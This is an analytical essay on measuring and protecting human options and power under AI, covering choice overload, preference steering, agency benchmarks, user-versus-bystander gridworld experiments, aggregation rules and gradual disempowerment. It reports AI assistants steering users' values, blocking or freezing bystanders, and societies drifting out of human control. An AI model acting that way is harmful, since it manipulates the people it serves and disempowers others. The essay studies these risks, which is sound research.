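People also restrict their own later choices, as when a smoker asks a friend to hide her cigarettes. In a Tanner Lecture, Schelling distinguishes this from an ordinary change of mood, such as wanting company in the morning and solitude at night, where the two wishes don't conflict. Kamala, the film fan whose tastes vary from night to night, has this kind of change of mood, and a longer list of films can serve her in every mood. But if the smoker gets what she wants tonight, she loses what she wanted this morning, so an AI that helps her has to choose which wish to serve.

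The measures of power differ on her request. When a person acts alone, giving up an action can never raise her channel capacity, but it can raise her individual power. Suppose she has a 20% chance of quitting if she tries, and a 100% chance of smoking tonight if she wants to. With ζ = 2, these two goals contribute 0.2² + 1² = 1.04. If her friend hides the cigarettes, her chance of quitting rises to 90% and she still has a 60% chance of finding them if she looks, so the sum rises to 0.9² + 0.6² = 1.17. If the friend throws the cigarettes away and she can't get any more, she is certain to quit but has no chance of smoking, so the sum falls to 1² + 0² = 1. An AI that protected her individual power could therefore agree to hide the cigarettes but not to destroy them, even if she asked it to.

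### Choice overload

Psychologists have tested whether having many options makes people choose badly or not at all. In *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment at Draeger's, an expensive supermarket in California, where a tasting display offered shoppers either 6 or 24 jams. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only about 3% of them bought a jar, compared with about 30% at the smaller one.

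The result became famous. Scientific American's *The Tyranny of Choice* presented abundant choice as a frequent cause of misery. According to Reason (2004), the psychologist Barry Schwartz cited Iyengar's work to dispute President Bush's claim that expanding people's options would help solve problems in education and health care.

Later evidence was much weaker. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 studies in 2010 and found an average effect of almost zero. Some studies found that more choice did harm, and others found that it helped. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, or when people are short of time, don't already know what they like, or have to choose rather than just browse.

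Most of this research concerns shopping and measures reactions soon after the choice. It is therefore weak evidence about choosing an occupation, where a few weeks of difficult comparison may bring benefits for decades. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues found in 2008, using data from 56 countries, that the extent to which a society allows free choice has a large effect on happiness, but they measured how free people felt rather than how many options they had. On balance, the evidence gives an AI good reason to make large sets of options easier to use, and little reason to remove options.

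### The best size for a menu

Heitzig and Potham derive a form of choice overload from their measure of individual power. Their model has k options, each leading to a different result, and the person wants one of these results. She picks the right option with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β is her precision. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. Every extra option is another chance to go wrong. Since there are k possible goals with the same attainability C, her power is

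I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ C

The first term grows as the menu gets longer, while the second falls. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), so the best menu size is k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19.

| Options | Chance that she gets what she wants | Individual power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2 bits |
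| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 91 | 18% | 1.60 bits | 6.51 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 bits | 9.97 bits |

An AI that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options for ever. The formula avoids this, but 19 options is an odd ideal, since the person would fail to get what she wants almost half the time. The best number of options also depends heavily on both parameters. It is about 6 at β = 2 and about 147 at β = 5, so an AI that underestimates people's competence would offer them far fewer options.

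Menus of 4 and 91 options give a person the same individual power, so an AI constrained only to keep that power from falling could delete 87 of her 91 options, including the one she wants.

The model also ignores how the AI presents the options. Suppose the AI sorts 100 options into ten groups of ten, and the person chooses a group and then an option within it, with β = 3 each time. She makes each choice correctly with probability 0.69, so she gets what she wants 48% of the time. If we ignore the delay of the extra step, her power is 4.5 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the unsorted list and 2.4 bits for the "best" menu of 19. Online shops with millions of products depend on categories and search boxes for the same reason.

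People can also delegate. A person has more freedom if she can either compare hundreds of health plans herself or ask an expert for a shortlist than if only one of these is open to her. An AI can therefore spare people effort by offering a shortlist while keeping the full list available.

### Dangerous and addictive options

A fence at the top of a steep staircase removes an option but may protect many others. Suppose a woman with poor balance can do nine things at home, including going down to the cellar. A fence would leave her with eight. Without it, she has a 0.1% chance of falling each day, and a fall would leave her with only two.

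Today the fence removes one of her options. Without it, the average number of things she can do on day t is 2 + 7 × 0.999^t, which drops below the eight she would have with the fence after about 154 days. A planner that looks a week ahead would therefore leave the stairs open, and one that looks a year ahead would block them. If her daily risk were 1%, the fence would leave her with more options on average after about 15 days. If the planner assumed that people never stumble, as channel capacity calculations do, it would always count the fence as reducing her options.

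A gate is usually better than either. If she can open it, she keeps all nine options. If it also cuts her daily risk to 0.01%, the fence does better only after more than four years. Like a request for confirmation, a gate prevents accidents but still lets people do what they have decided to do.

Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that takes a person's future power into account to make a similar trade-off before giving her the means to harm herself. Having the means increases her power, but using them may reduce it far more, so the robot provides them only if it predicts that she most probably won't use them. A robot that counted only her present power would provide them regardless. The robot that considers future power would be even less likely to give her the means to harm others, because Heitzig and Potham's measure gives extra weight to the people with the least power.

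Cigarettes are a harder case because people choose to smoke them. Smoking kills up to half of long-term smokers, and addiction makes it hard to stop, so a ban could increase a person's options over her lifetime. Liberals can accept this argument and still favour choice in general, because it objects only to an option that destroys others. But the same reasoning would justify banning mountaineering if the AI judged the risk to be high enough. Interfering is easier to justify with addicted smokers, many of whom want to quit, than with a climber who has accepted the danger and would do so again.

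### Options that people keep but never use

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (Almost) All We Need* (2022) argues that an AI could serve people well by increasing their empowerment, without needing a full account of human values. Nearly any long-term plan depends on things like health, knowledge and money, so Cannell expects an AI that promotes people's empowerment to act much like one that promotes their long-term goals.

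Charlie Steiner and other commenters objected that an AI that preserves people's options would want them to save and never spend. Someone with £100 could buy dinner or a hundred other things, but once she spends it on dinner, she can't buy any of the others. Another commenter gave examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. All of these people give up options to do something they care about.

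Cannell accepted that long-term empowerment favours saving, and suggested two remedies. One is to discount the future at the rate people do, so that the AI would give up some long-term wealth for short-term choice. The other is to learn what people want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term. He thought short-term wants would be much easier to model. When a commenter mentioned the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered instead of landing, Cannell blamed its short horizon, because a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would keep more options by landing safely.

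The first remedy doesn't work by itself. Unless dinner makes the woman more capable in some way, she has fewer options afterwards at every future date. Discounting changes how much those losses count, but it can't turn them into gains. Cannell's second remedy gives the AI a reason to let her eat, because it adds what she wants to the calculation. But the AI again has to know people's values, at least in the short term, and somebody has to decide where the short term ends.

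A constraint causes less trouble because it doesn't require the AI to build up anyone's savings. But if the AI may never reduce what the woman can do, it still can't book her table or pay the bill. The obvious exception is for options she knowingly uses up, including when she asks the AI to act for her. This would also cover the herder who sells his animals. But the exception is only as good as her reasons for asking, which the AI may have influenced.

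### A full menu and a steered chooser

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI that tries to satisfy people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because people who want simple, predictable things are easier to satisfy. They add that people may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't. The brain seems to produce the feeling of control partly by comparing what happened with what it expected, and this comparison doesn't show where an intention came from.

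Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the idea with simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions. The actions have different chances of success but the same average reward. In one simulation, an AI only watches a person who chooses at random. It still comes to favour some actions because it learns from recent rewards. It ranks one action best 31% of the time and another only 18%.

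In the next simulation, the value the person places on each of four actions drifts at random for 10,000 steps, and the person generally keeps choosing among all four. Then an AI starts recommending whichever action it thinks the person values most, and each recommendation slightly increases that value. This effect is only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but the person ends up choosing a single action almost all the time.

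Arithmetic explains much of this. If each random change has size 1, most of them cancel, and 10,000 of them typically add up to a movement of about 100. If the nudges all go in the same direction, they add up to 10,000/200 = 50. Feedback explains the rest, because a more valued action gets more recommendations. The simulation shows that weak but consistent influence can matter, but not that real people respond this way. It leaves out boredom, friends with other ideas and annoyance at the recommendations.

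All four actions remain available, so neither the number of options nor the channel capacity falls. Effective empowerment, which depends on how people actually behave, does fall when someone always makes the same choice. But it would fall just as far for someone who always took the same road because he liked it best, so it can't distinguish steering from a settled preference.

Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI should estimate how its actions affect a person's future goals and apply an extra penalty whenever a goal becomes less valuable or harder to achieve. The penalty prevents a large gain in one goal from making up for the loss of another. In their simulation, however, they used a much simpler rule, a hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any action. This preserved the variety of choices, as one would expect. The simpler rule may also be more useful, because it limits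 how far the AI can change what a person wants and doesn't require a forecast of her whole future.

A limit on influence also addresses a problem that a commenter raised with Cannell. An AI could make a person hungrier for power so that she later acquires more resources. Cannell replied that a very capable AI would find it more effective to create the wealth for her directly. That may be true, but the reply depends on manipulation being less efficient, because a measure of her resources does not itself penalise manipulation.

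### Measuring how assistants affect their users

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six kinds of behaviour that they think support a user's agency, and tested 25 language models on them. For each kind, each model received 500 messages from simulated users, and another model scored its replies.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
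| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or a personal adviser | 33.0% |
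| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information that matters | 24.2% |

The test of value manipulation comes closest to measuring steering. For example, a simulated user who cares a great deal about palindromes has to choose between a palindrome and more money. Many models pushed the user towards the money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test, at 25.1%. An assistant can therefore leave every decision to the user and still steer people with unusual values towards ordinary choices.

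Newer models didn't always score higher. Several of the latest models tested, released in mid-2025, scored between 62% and 81% on asking questions, while twelve older ones scored under 10%. But Claude models' scores on social boundaries fell from about 90% to between 12% and 24% within a generation. All of these models are now out of date, and the test covers only single replies to invented users. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that people disagree about what supports agency. Someone who wants an assistant to make a decision for her loses an option when it refuses.

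In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that the user would come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

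Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it and said the messages hadn't sounded like them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, because people who regret something often don't come back to say so.

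In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe risk more favorably than average. This is a problem for any constraint that relies on complaints, because the people most affected may be among the most satisfied. Moderate or severe risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in who gave ratings.

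These users kept all their options, since they could still have written their own messages or asked a friend for advice. Individual power would reflect the false beliefs if its model of behaviour included them, but it would not reflect a change in what the users wanted, because it gives every possible goal the same weight.

### Skills lost through disuse

People can also lose the ability to manage without an assistant. Sharma and colleagues argue that this loss need not be disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go if she has GPS. On their definition, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what they value or act on those values.

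This is reasonable as long as the GPS works. Suppose the planner's boats can take a villager to any of 16 places. Without the boats, he could reach 8 if he had learned to sail, but otherwise only 2. If the boat service has a 2% chance each year of failing for good, it has an 82% chance of still running after ten years. He can then reach an average of 14.5 places if he can sail and 13.4 if he can't. If the planner assumes that its boats will never fail, both figures are 16 and sailing lessons look like a waste of time.

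The average also doesn't show that everyone in the valley would lose the boats on the same day, so no neighbour could help. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot should assume it might break down, which gives the planner a reason to teach sailing. They propose a failure rate above 1 − γ, where γ is the robot's discount factor, so a robot with γ = 0.99 would assume a more than 1% chance of breaking down at each step. The planner could choose this rate without knowing how reliable its boats are.

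Lessons help only if people do the work themselves. In HumanAgencyBench's learning tests, students explicitly asked for guidance without the answer. The typical reply explained the method step by step and then gave the answer anyway.

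## When protecting one person's options reduces another's

An AI that protects a whole town's options can't always avoid taking some away, because people's options depend on one another's. The simplest conflicts are over things that only a few people can use at once. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms and the best time slots. This gives the manager more options but makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

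Other goods are positional, meaning their worth depends on how their owner ranks against other people. Suppose ten equally good students apply for one college place, so each has a 10% chance. If an AI tutors one of them until her chance is 50%, the other nine have about 5.6% each. If it tutors all ten equally well, each still has a 10% chance. The chances always add up to 100%, so the AI can't raise one student's chance without lowering someone else's.

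### Power over other people

Some options give one person power over others. Suppose one family in the valley owns the only bridge to the market and can close it to their neighbour. If the planner builds a second bridge, the family loses the option of cutting the neighbour off.

Under individual power, which combines a person's chances of reaching each possible goal, this is a loss like any other. At first, the family can choose whether the neighbour stays connected, which gives them 1 bit of power. Once the second bridge is built, he is connected whatever they want, so they have 0 bits. Before then, the neighbour can always stay at home, but if the family is equally likely to want either result, he has only a 50% chance of reaching the market. With ζ = 2, his power is log₂(1² + 0.5²), or 0.32 bits, and the second bridge raises it to 1 bit. He gains 0.68 bits and the family loses 1, so the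 bridge lowers the total for the two households. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not study people's ability to affect each other's power.

Few people would accept that result, and the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom helps to explain why. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* (Schmidt, 2020) describes the theory as holding that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices without the other controlling that power. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he is still unfree, because everything he can do depends on his master's will. A friend's power to visit you isn't domination, because you can shut the door, ask her to leave, or call the police if she breaks in while you are away. On this view, the neighbour is unfree even if the family never closes the bridge, and ending the family's power over him is part of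 making him free.

A designer who left all power over others out of the calculation would go too far. Voters who can remove a mayor have power over her, and most people would want an AI to preserve it. Pettit's test suggests leaving out only those powers that the people subject to them can't prevent, stop or penalize. This seems the best rule available, though it requires the AI to judge whether courts, elections and contracts really give people control. An AI that judged this badly might try to protect people's freedom by taking away a town council's powers.

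The test also applies to the planner. If the planner could flood the valley and nobody could stop it, it would dominate everyone living there, however carefully it protected their options. An option constraint can make an AI behave like a kind master, but people need some control over the AI to be free in Pettit's sense.

### Users and bystanders

Yang and colleagues study the conflict in its simplest form, with a user, an assistant that learns to help the user, and a bystander whose interests play no part in the assistant's training. They measure effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry into later states, and add it up over a whole episode with later steps counting for less. If J is the bystander's total, the loss that the assistant causes is

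D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero.

They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment from then on and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the reference assistant. Let η be the number of extra trade-offs the trained assistant makes, again with later ones counting for less. Let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander must lose if η · δ > ε. For example, if η is 6 and δ is 0.5 bits, the extra trade-offs lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 3 bits. If the bystander gains at most 2 bits elsewhere, the net loss is at least 1 bit.

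This is little more than a restatement, but it identifies the cause correctly. In a narrow passage, the assistant can help the user by blocking the bystander. Whether the bystander loses options depends on how often the assistant does so.

To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. In the main tests, each world had 25 squares. The user and the bystander took the shortest path to their own goal squares, and whenever one arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained the assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and used an assistant that acted at random as the reference. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

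| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of training gave similar results for the weaker assistants, and the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The choice of training mattered a great deal for the stronger assistants. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, and that freezing the bystander effectively removes that noise. The estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant trained on that estimate has less reason to freeze the bystander.

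More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Among assistants trained to raise empowerment, the share of layouts with a loss for the bystander fell from 56% to 31% when the assistants could move any box instead of only those beside them. This is probably because they had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way, as the weaker assistants often did. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and then stood in it.

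The rates range from 27% to 96%, and the formal definition counts any loss, however small. The 96% rate shows that helping a user tends to harm others, but the rates between 43% and 61% don't, because an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to hurt them would cause a loss in about half of all layouts. The two lowest rates suggest that those bystanders usually did no worse than with a random assistant.

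Whether the bystander counts as disempowered also depends on which assistant the trained one is compared with. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because the reference was an assistant acting at random, which sometimes moves the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. When assistants can freeze people, a random one presumably sometimes freezes the bystander, which makes it easier for the trained one to look harmless.

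The experiments also leave out how people react. The simulated bystander never learned to avoid the assistant and couldn't complain or ask the user to stop it. Real bystanders might limit the damage in these ways if they knew which assistant was responsible.

### Rules for many people

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where each person had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. An assistant trained to raise the sum of both people's empowerment improved the bystander's position in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less. The researchers weighted both people equally and point out that the method doesn't determine what the weights should be. The assistant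 would also need to know what every bystander is able to do.

Adding up gains and losses across people is only one way to judge a change. A stricter rule forbids the AI to reduce anyone's options. This protects everybody, but it also gives a veto to anyone who would lose options, including the family with the bridge. A third rule sets a minimum for each person, like Nussbaum's thresholds, and permits any change that leaves nobody below it.

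Heitzig and Potham propose a fourth. If I is one person's individual power in bits, the power of the whole population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where the sum has one term for each person and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure resists inequality. People with little power have large terms, and these lower P. Someone with enormous power has a term close to zero, so adding such a person to the population changes almost nothing. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions much like those for individual power. It must not matter who has which amount of power, for example, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must increase P.

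Suppose the planner can divide £10,000 between two people, and every £1,000 gives its owner 1 bit of power. Their power totals 10 bits however the planner divides the money. With ξ = 2, P is 9 bits if they get half each and about 0 if one person gets everything. Heitzig and Potham's robot would favour an unequal split only if power rose very steeply with money.

The next table applies the four rules to three projects. The floor is 1 bit per person (a choice between two goals), and ξ is 2.

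| Project | No losses | Sum | Floor | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person falls from 6 bits to 5, and three rise from 1 to 3 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One person falls from 1 bit to 0, and three rise from 1 to 5 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One person falls from 1 bit to 0, and 1,000 rise from 1 to 1.01 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

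### Protecting a person's last choice

The second project illustrates a result that Heitzig and Potham prove. With ξ = 2, a person with 1 bit has a term of 2⁻², or ¼, so the terms of four such people add up to 1 and P = 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term becomes 2⁰ = 1. The other three people's terms shrink towards zero as they gain power, but the total stays above 1 and P stays below 0, so no gain to them can make up for the loss. In general, gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others can't make up for such a loss.

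*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* uses ξ = 1, which gives this protection only against gains to one other person. This setting still allows ordinary trades. For example, if someone with 100 goals loses one, a gain of two by another person with 100 makes up for it, and so does a gain of five by someone with 200.

Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme. They defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights that others' gains can't override. If a person has only one possible future, giving her neighbours more choices doesn't give her any. Strong protection also limits the damage if the AI overestimates what others will gain. A planner that simply adds up gains and losses could take everything from a few people because of a mistaken forecast.

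However, the rule can block very large benefits. For example, three people with two possible occupations each would have to give up a thousand new ones so that a fourth could keep a choice of two. If the list of goals is poor, the protected choice may even be trivial, such as between a red car and a blue one.

The formula also fits poorly with the idea of minimal rights, because it doesn't treat a person's last bit differently from any other. If four people can each reach 1,024 goals, it forbids reducing one of them to 512, whatever the other three gain. A right to some choice in life doesn't justify giving the same protection to someone with hundreds of options.

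It also protects a person's last choice much less in a large population. With four others instead of three, the planner may take that choice away if each of the four rises above 2 bits. With 1,000 others, each needs to gain only about 0.002 bits, the equivalent of going from 2 goals to 2.003. To rule this out, a designer would have to raise ξ to about 10, which would make P depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

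Finally, the formula accounts for how power is distributed but not who has it. If a woman loses her last choice and a man who had none gains one, P stays the same. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power at each moment before they combine moments, so P is also the same whether one person lacks power every day or everyone takes a turn. They also describe a version that first calculates each person's power over a lifetime, which would distinguish these cases, but they chose the other order mainly for practical reasons.

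A floor for each person is therefore a better way to protect anyone's last choice, and easier to explain to the people it protects. The formula could still help divide whatever the AI can provide above the floor, or choose among bad outcomes when the AI can't keep everyone above the floor.

### Free to leave, but not together

All four rules start from what each person can do separately. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can also be unfree as a group. In his example, which Schmidt discusses, ten people are in a locked room with one key. Whoever uses the key can leave, but the door then shuts for good on the other nine. Nobody uses it, so each of the ten is still free to leave, but they aren't free to leave together. Cohen thought workers under capitalism were in a similar position, because even if each is free to rise out of the working class, they can't all do so.

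A planner that counts options person by person can easily count the same option more than once. Suppose a dam puts ten herders out of work and creates one job that any of them could do. The planner would count ten new options, one for each herder, but only one herder can take the job, and the other nine will be unemployed.

Individual power avoids the mistake if the AI's model predicts that people will compete. Suppose each of the other nine prisoners wants to leave with probability ½, and everyone who wants to leave is equally likely to reach the key first. A prisoner who tries to leave then has about a 20% chance of succeeding. But if the model predicts that nobody else will try, as in Cohen's story, the chance is 100%. The measure can therefore rate workers as freer when most of them have given up, because fewer people then compete.

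One possible repair is to count a freedom only if everyone can use it at the same time. The philosopher John Gray objects that a telephone network can't carry everyone's calls at once, and nobody thinks this makes its subscribers unfree. Matthew Kramer suggests instead that leaving is worth less to a prisoner if it means trapping nine others. Schmidt replies with a variation in which the other nine are criminals who deserve to stay, so an innocent prisoner would do nothing wrong by leaving. But if she has to wait two hours first, her freedom still depends on whether one of them leaves before her.

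Schmidt's own solution is that the prisoners dominate one another. Any one of them could take away nearly all of the others' options, while a single telephone subscriber has no such power. Societal freedom can then still be a total of individual freedom, provided individual freedom includes not being at someone else's mercy. Workers rarely trap each other by getting promoted, so Schmidt explains their case differently. They depend on employers, universities and lenders whose decisions they can't control, and they often have to take on debts that rule out other plans.

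Heitzig and Potham also mention measuring the power of groups directly, by asking which shared goals a group could reach if its members worked together. The ten prisoners would then have little power as a group, whatever each could do alone. But ten people can form 1,023 different groups, and a town of 1,000 can form more than anyone could list. Schmidt objects that there is no obvious way to decide which groups count, since a person belongs to a class, perhaps a church, and the set of everyone with the same surname. A designer could reasonably start with groups that already make decisions together, such as a union or a town council.

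### Gradual disempowerment

Group power matters most when a whole society loses influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI seizing control. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

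Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments rely on oil revenue or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. They also warn that one remedy can weaken another. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs by sharing out AI profits, those people lose economic influence over the government, which gains influence over them.

In the milder version of this future, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may have more options than ever. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than before but have little influence in the states around them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real say in where civilisation is going.

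Measures of individual options can almost entirely miss this kind of loss. Suppose 1,001 people in the valley vote on whether to keep the lake high or low. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote decides the result about 2.5% of the time, so she gets the level she wants with probability 0.513. If the planner then ignores the vote and picks a level for its own reasons, her chance falls to 0.5. With ζ = 2, she loses about 0.07 bits. If she can already reach 19 goals in the rest of her life, gaining a twentieth goal more than makes up for this loss.

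The voters as a group could previously get either level for certain, which was worth 1 bit. Now the level is random from their point of view, which is worth −1 bit. In a country with ten million voters, each person would lose about 0.0007 bits, but the group would still lose 2 bits, as in the valley.

Constraints on individual AI systems can also miss harm that the systems cause together. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI does exactly what its owner asked. Suppose a hundred firms are about to replace their managers with AI systems, and each system checks whether its actions would leave people with fewer options than if it did nothing. If a competitor would take over the business anyway, people's options are the same in both cases, so every system passes the test. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this as many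 small and often sensible acts of delegation that together weaken humanity's ability to choose its own goals.

This argument rests on incentives rather than observed events. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing, and people will keep losing influence, without interruption. People might strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to buy from automated firms while they still have the power to do so. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the process could begin before AI systems can replace people entirely. Workers would first compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, more and more important work will go to them.

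Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the problem across whole societies by measuring the share of economic output that comes from AI, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create themselves. These figures would reveal changes that no single firm's AI could detect. But they wouldn't measure how the remaining human influence is distributed, so a country where a few owners of AI companies made every major decision could score as well as one where millions of people shared those decisions.

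## Whether protecting options still permits large transformations

Option constraints are attractive mainly because they allow the world to change. The AI planner's dam, which would end fishing and herding but create nine new livelihoods, is a fair test of this. Whether the dam is acceptable depends heavily on which rule is used.

| Rule | Verdict on the dam | What the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|
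| State constraint | Forbidden | The landscape is among the things the rule measures |
| Set inclusion (every old option must survive) | Forbidden | Fishing in the new lake isn't the same option as fishing in the river, or herding has nowhere else to go |
| Counting | Allowed, since 4 options become 11 | All eleven count equally, and anyone could take up any of them |
| Empowerment | Allowed, since 2 bits become about 3.46 | As for counting, and people always succeed at what they choose |
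| Individual power, with ζ = 2 | Allowed if people have at least a 47% chance at each new livelihood | Livelihoods are the only goals, and delays don't matter |
| Thresholds on central capabilities | Allowed on conditions | Nobody falls below any threshold at any stage |
| London and Heidari's second condition | Forbidden | At least one herder values living with animals, and no new job offers that |
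| Attainable utility preservation | Depends on λ | The planner's gains in ability count against the dam as well as its losses |

Set inclusion permits large projects as long as they do not remove existing options. Suppose the planner builds a smaller dam upstream, with a fish ladder and enough dry pasture for the herds, and adds a hospital and a railway as well as the nine new livelihoods. The valley may change more than under the original plan, but the town keeps its four existing livelihoods and ends up with thirteen. A strict rule can therefore change a plan without stopping it, provided a version without losses exists and somebody can afford it.

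Unlike a count of options, individual power takes account of people who want one of the new jobs and fail to get it. If farming and trading are certain and each new job has a probability p of success, the sum of squares is 4 before the dam and 2 + 9p² afterwards. Power rises only if p is above √(2/9), or about 47%. If there is work for only one applicant in three, the sum falls to 3, so the dam fails on this measure.

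A threshold rule allows two ways of life to end, but only under demanding conditions. The new work has to feed and house everyone, and sick people need a route to the clinic that will still be reliable next year. Nussbaum's list includes taking part in politics, so a planner that floods the valley without giving the town a say might break the rule even if everyone ends up richer. Timing also matters, because if the lake fills in the first year and the new jobs start in the fourth, the herders go three years without an income unless somebody pays them.

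Suppose the planner uses attainable utility preservation and has two auxiliary goals, running a factory and raising cattle. It could score 2 on the factory and 8 on the cattle if it did nothing, or 9 and 3 if it built the dam. The penalty counts both the gain of 7 and the loss of 5, for a total of 12, and the scale is 10. With λ = 0.9, the planner loses 0.9 × 12/10 = 1.08, which is more than a reward of 1 for supplying electricity, so it does not build the dam. If only losses counted, it would lose 0.9 × 5/10 = 0.45 and build it.

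Turner and colleagues also let the designer divide an action's penalty by the penalty for some mild action instead of by the scale. If planting a hedge has a penalty of 0.1, the dam's penalty equals that of 120 hedges, and the planner builds the dam only if λ is below 1/120. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task might be misspecified. On that reading, the method permits large projects only when the designer already trusts the instructions.

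Turner planned to start with a heavy penalty and lower it until the AI did something useful. This avoids catastrophe if a catastrophe requires far more power than a reasonable plan does, perhaps ten times as much. That is plausible for tidying a warehouse. But rebuilding a country's electricity system might require as much power as a catastrophe would, in which case no value of the penalty weight λ would allow the rebuilding and still prevent the catastrophe.

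### Non-obstruction

Turner has also described a standard that refers directly to people's prospects. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if people would do at least as well at every goal in the set with the AI switched on as with it switched off:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S

Here S is the set of goals, and V_P is how well people would do at goal P if they pursued it with their actual abilities, given what the AI does.

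The AI may not know which goal a person has, so it can usually meet this standard for many goals only by leaving her some control. Turner gives the example of someone who asks an AI to help her buy shoes. If she would end up with blue shoes no matter what color she preferred, the AI has obstructed most of her possible preferences and probably manipulated her.

The standard allows vast changes. Suppose these are one person's chances in the valley, where the planner would flood the old pasture but open a new one in the hills:

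| Goal | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Earn a good living | 80% | 95% |
| Survive a serious illness | 50% | 90% |
| Travel abroad | 10% | 60% |
| Make a living from animals | 60% | 65% |
| Graze a herd on the valley floor | 60% | 0% |

If S contains only the first four goals, the planner may flood the valley floor, move the town and replace most of its economy. Adding the fifth goal forbids the dam. S can't contain every goal, because switching on any AI defeats the goal of a world without one. Turner would also be happy for an AI to obstruct torture. So somebody has to choose which goals S contains, and they can make the standard stricter or looser by describing the same wish narrowly or broadly.

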